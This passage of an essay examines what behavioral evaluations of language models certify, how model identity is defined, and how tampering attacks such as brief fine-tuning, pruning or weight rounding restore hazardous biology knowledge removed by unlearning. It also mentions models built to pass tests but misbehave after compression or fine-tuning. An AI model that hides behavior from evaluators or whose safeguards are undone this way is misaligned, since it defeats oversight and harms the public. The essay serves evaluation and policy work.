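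A third version of the claim is that training may find simple functions because more weight settings compute them. Reordering the units doesn't support this argument, since it multiplies the count by the same number for nearly every function. Shen uses reordering to tighten a bound on the complexity of a class of networks, which doesn't favor one function over another. Redundancy is a better candidate, because a function that needs fewer units than the network has can be computed by infinitely many weight settings. But some of those settings have duplicate units and others have units that the network ignores, and the two kinds respond differently to pruning and further training. So even if counting explains why training finds a simple function, it doesn't predict how the resulting network will respond to change.

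## What does a behavioral evaluation certify?

People who decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model usually see test results rather than weights. Suppose a developer sends a language model 3,000 prompts and judges all 3,000 replies acceptable. A reader might take this result to support any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| *Record*: the model behaved well on the tested prompts | Reliable grading |
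| *Generalization*: it will behave well on other prompts | A random sample of the prompts it will receive, and a search for prompts that cause bad behavior |
| *Durability*: it will still behave well after a given modification | Tests of modified copies, or knowledge of the weights and training |

If the 3,000 prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive, zero failures puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million prompts a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The calculation doesn't cover users who search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) points out that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A tester can try very few of them, so the worst behavior found is a lower bound on the worst the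 model can produce.

Even a behavioral test on every possible input couldn't establish durability. Networks S and N, from the discussion of relearning, would get the same result on every behavioral test, yet S regains its missing skill much faster. A durability claim must also specify which modifications it covers, because no model would stay safe under every possible change. Someone could, for example, overwrite all its weights with those of an unsafe model.

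### When are two models the same?

A test result carries over from one model to another only if the two are the same in some relevant respect. *Position* (Glukhov, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that neither behavior nor weights are enough to establish that they are. Tests on a finite set of inputs can prove that two models differ but not that they are the same. Weights don't uniquely identify a model either, because every model has many exact equivalents with different weights.

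Glukhov concludes that anyone who calls two models the same should state the equivalence relation, the rule that decides which differences count. The rule could be agreement within a stated tolerance on a stated range of inputs. It could also be a standard form for the weights, like the one Farrugia-Roberts worked out for small tanh networks, or a set of criteria for when two training runs count as producing the same system. A quantized model might be the same as the original under the first rule but not the second.

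Identical weights run with the same software compute the same function, so someone who only wants to confirm that a company is running the model it tested can check that the tested and deployed weight files match. If the files differ, this check can't show whether the two models behave differently, because different weights can compute the same function.

The paper is about identity and reports no experiments. It doesn't address how models respond to change, but the three opposing views it considers look different when durability matters.

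One view is that two models are the same for practical purposes if their outputs match within an acceptable tolerance. Glukhov objects that nobody can verify the match beyond the tested inputs, and that someone could alter a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input. This objection is strong where an attacker is involved. In ordinary use, testing a random sample of inputs can support a claim that the outputs match within tolerance, though it can't guarantee it. A worse problem for this view is that models whose outputs match now may not match after both are changed in the same way. Even a proof of exact equivalence wouldn't rule this out, since rounding ruined only one of two equivalent versions of MobileNetV2.

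Glukhov argues that defining a model by its weights requires choosing a standard form, because huge numbers of weight settings are equivalent. But the right form depends on what will be done to the model. A form that undoes rescaling would treat the two versions of MobileNetV2 as one model. A form that only sorts the hidden units is safe for fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, but not always for rounding weights in small groups.

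**Controlling the process is enough.** On this view, a trained model's identity matters less than its documented training procedure. Glukhov objects that someone still has to decide when two training runs count as producing the same system. The 50 copies of BERT described earlier support him, since their training differed only in the random seed, but their error rates on one set of sentences varied widely. A training record can still be useful evidence of durability. In the Korean experiment, the two students had nearly the same outputs but differed in their training history and relearning speed.

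### Tests that modify the model

The most direct evidence of durability comes from modifying a copy of the model and testing it again. Che and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model. They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model by disturbing its internal activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it.

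The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in the relearning experiments, where random guessing scores 25%. The scores for each unlearning method come from the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
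| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering raised circuit breaking's score by 40 points and TAR's by only 8, even though circuit breaking looks almost as secure as TAR when both are tested with prompts alone. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, which seems to have made the model resist tampering but also left it barely able to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning on biology text classed as harmless raised the score by more than 25 points.

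Tampering also took little compute. The two methods that use gradients to search for a prompt needed between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model), while Che and colleagues list 1 to 16 forward and backward passes for fine-tuning. These counts are a rough guide to compute, because the passes processed different amounts of text and some fine-tuning runs in the appendix took up to 50 steps.

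Che and colleagues also argue that tampering with a model is useful even to evaluators who care only about prompts. They borrow a principle from engineers, who test a building against heavier loads than they expect it to carry. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a private attack, which the UK AI Security Institute ran and most of the team couldn't see, in 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning tests might therefore help evaluators anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

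The warning isn't very specific. Seven of the eight selected checkpoints scored between 57% and 71% after tampering, so the test hardly separates models that a prompt attack could exploit from those it couldn't. The 65 models also came from one base model and mostly from eight training runs, so they are far from independent. Success in recovering answers to WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted performance on a different biology test from the Institute.

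### What developers test before releasing weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it, so its developer needs evidence before release that the model's behavior will persist after modification. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model," including fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did it. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The biology version could browse the web, and the cybersecurity version practiced on hacking exercises. They then compared both with other models:

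- Both scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in these areas.
- Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people can do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model didn't reach the High level even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

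OpenAI tested how much new ability a skilled attacker could add, whereas Che and colleagues tested whether suppressed knowledge would come back. OpenAI's test takes much more work and compute, since it requires new training environments and long runs instead of a few steps. A low score after a serious attempt is good evidence about attackers with similar skill and resources. It is weaker evidence about later attackers, who may have better training methods and can still use the weights, since nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

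Tests that modify the model have the same asymmetry Glukhov describes. They can show that a model's safety doesn't survive a particular modification, but not that it would survive untested ones. Researchers have built models that pass tests as released and misbehave after compression or fine-tuning, so an evaluator can't assume that untested modifications are harmless.

Common standards would at least make such tests comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defenses in a single framework and covers both malicious tampering and ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety by accident. It measures usefulness as well as harmfulness, which matters because a model that has lost most of its abilities can look safe, as TAR shows.

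### How EU rules treat modified models

Under the European Union's AI Act, who is responsible for a modified model depends on whether it counts as a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use one criterion for the company that developed the original model and another for everyone else.

For the original provider, a model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterward, before or after release. The Commission defines "model" broadly because, according to the guidelines, quantization, distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. In Glukhov's terms, the equivalence relation is one of process, so a quantized version counts as the same model because of where it came from, regardless of how it behaves.

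Providers of the most advanced models must still retest versions that count as one model. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. For smaller models, the Act's rules for general-purpose models require documentation and a copyright policy but not this risk assessment.

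Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

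The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behavior changes. For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the threshold corresponds to fine-tuning on about 333 billion. The single training step that undid most of the unlearning methods used at most 33,000 tokens, about a ten-millionth as many. Rounding the weights can restore removed knowledge without any training.

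The threshold is only indicative, though, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. A small modification that greatly increased a model's risk could in principle make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, limits the new responsibility to exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification passes the one-third mark. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

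The threshold determines who has legal duties, and it would be unreasonable to demand full documentation from everyone who briefly fine-tunes a model. But someone still has to assess small modifications. The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications that large will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which would require tests like OpenAI's.

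Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to them. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must have an independent outside evaluator assess each model, unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The article says that whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety work.

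Similar benchmark scores don't establish that the new version would respond to fine-tuning as the old one did. A provider who relied on the exemption for an open-weight model would need separate evidence of durability.

The European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models as of August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

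The Act applies a different test to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, under a recent amendment the rules will cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. Whether rounding a system's weights counts as a significant design change is the kind of question Glukhov wants regulators to answer explicitly.

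### Is behavior enough for a closed model?

Many companies never release their models' weights. If users can only send prompts and the company never changes the model, exactly equivalent models are interchangeable to users. The company still needs evidence about how the model handles new prompts, but not about how it responds to fine-tuning or pruning. The objection that behavioral tests miss durability then applies only if someone steals the weights.

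However, few deployed models stay fixed. A provider may quantize a model to make it cheaper to run, or train it further to fix a fault. The earlier test then describes a model no longer in use, and many answers may have changed even if the accuracy score is similar.

The provider can deal with this by testing the new version, and can reuse some of the old work. Suppose the original model passed all 3,000 prompts and the quantized version gives the same answer on 2,940 of them. Only the other 60 answers need grading, and if they are all acceptable, the new version has passed the whole test. This works well for short answers or a decision to refuse. It saves little work when the model writes long replies, because nearly all of them will differ in wording. The provider would also have to repeat any search for prompts an attacker could use, since a prompt that failed against the old version might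 succeed against the new one.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models through their service, so customers can change how a model behaves without seeing its weights. The Commission's guidelines say that control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier in such cases. Whoever that is, the provider needs evidence of durability for the kinds of fine-tuning it allows.

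A safety measure's durability also affects how much work each update creates. If training on unrelated text removes the measure, as it removed circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the provider has to restore it after each such update. Retesting would reveal the loss if the test covers that behavior, but the provider could have avoided the problem by fine-tuning a trial copy before choosing the measure.
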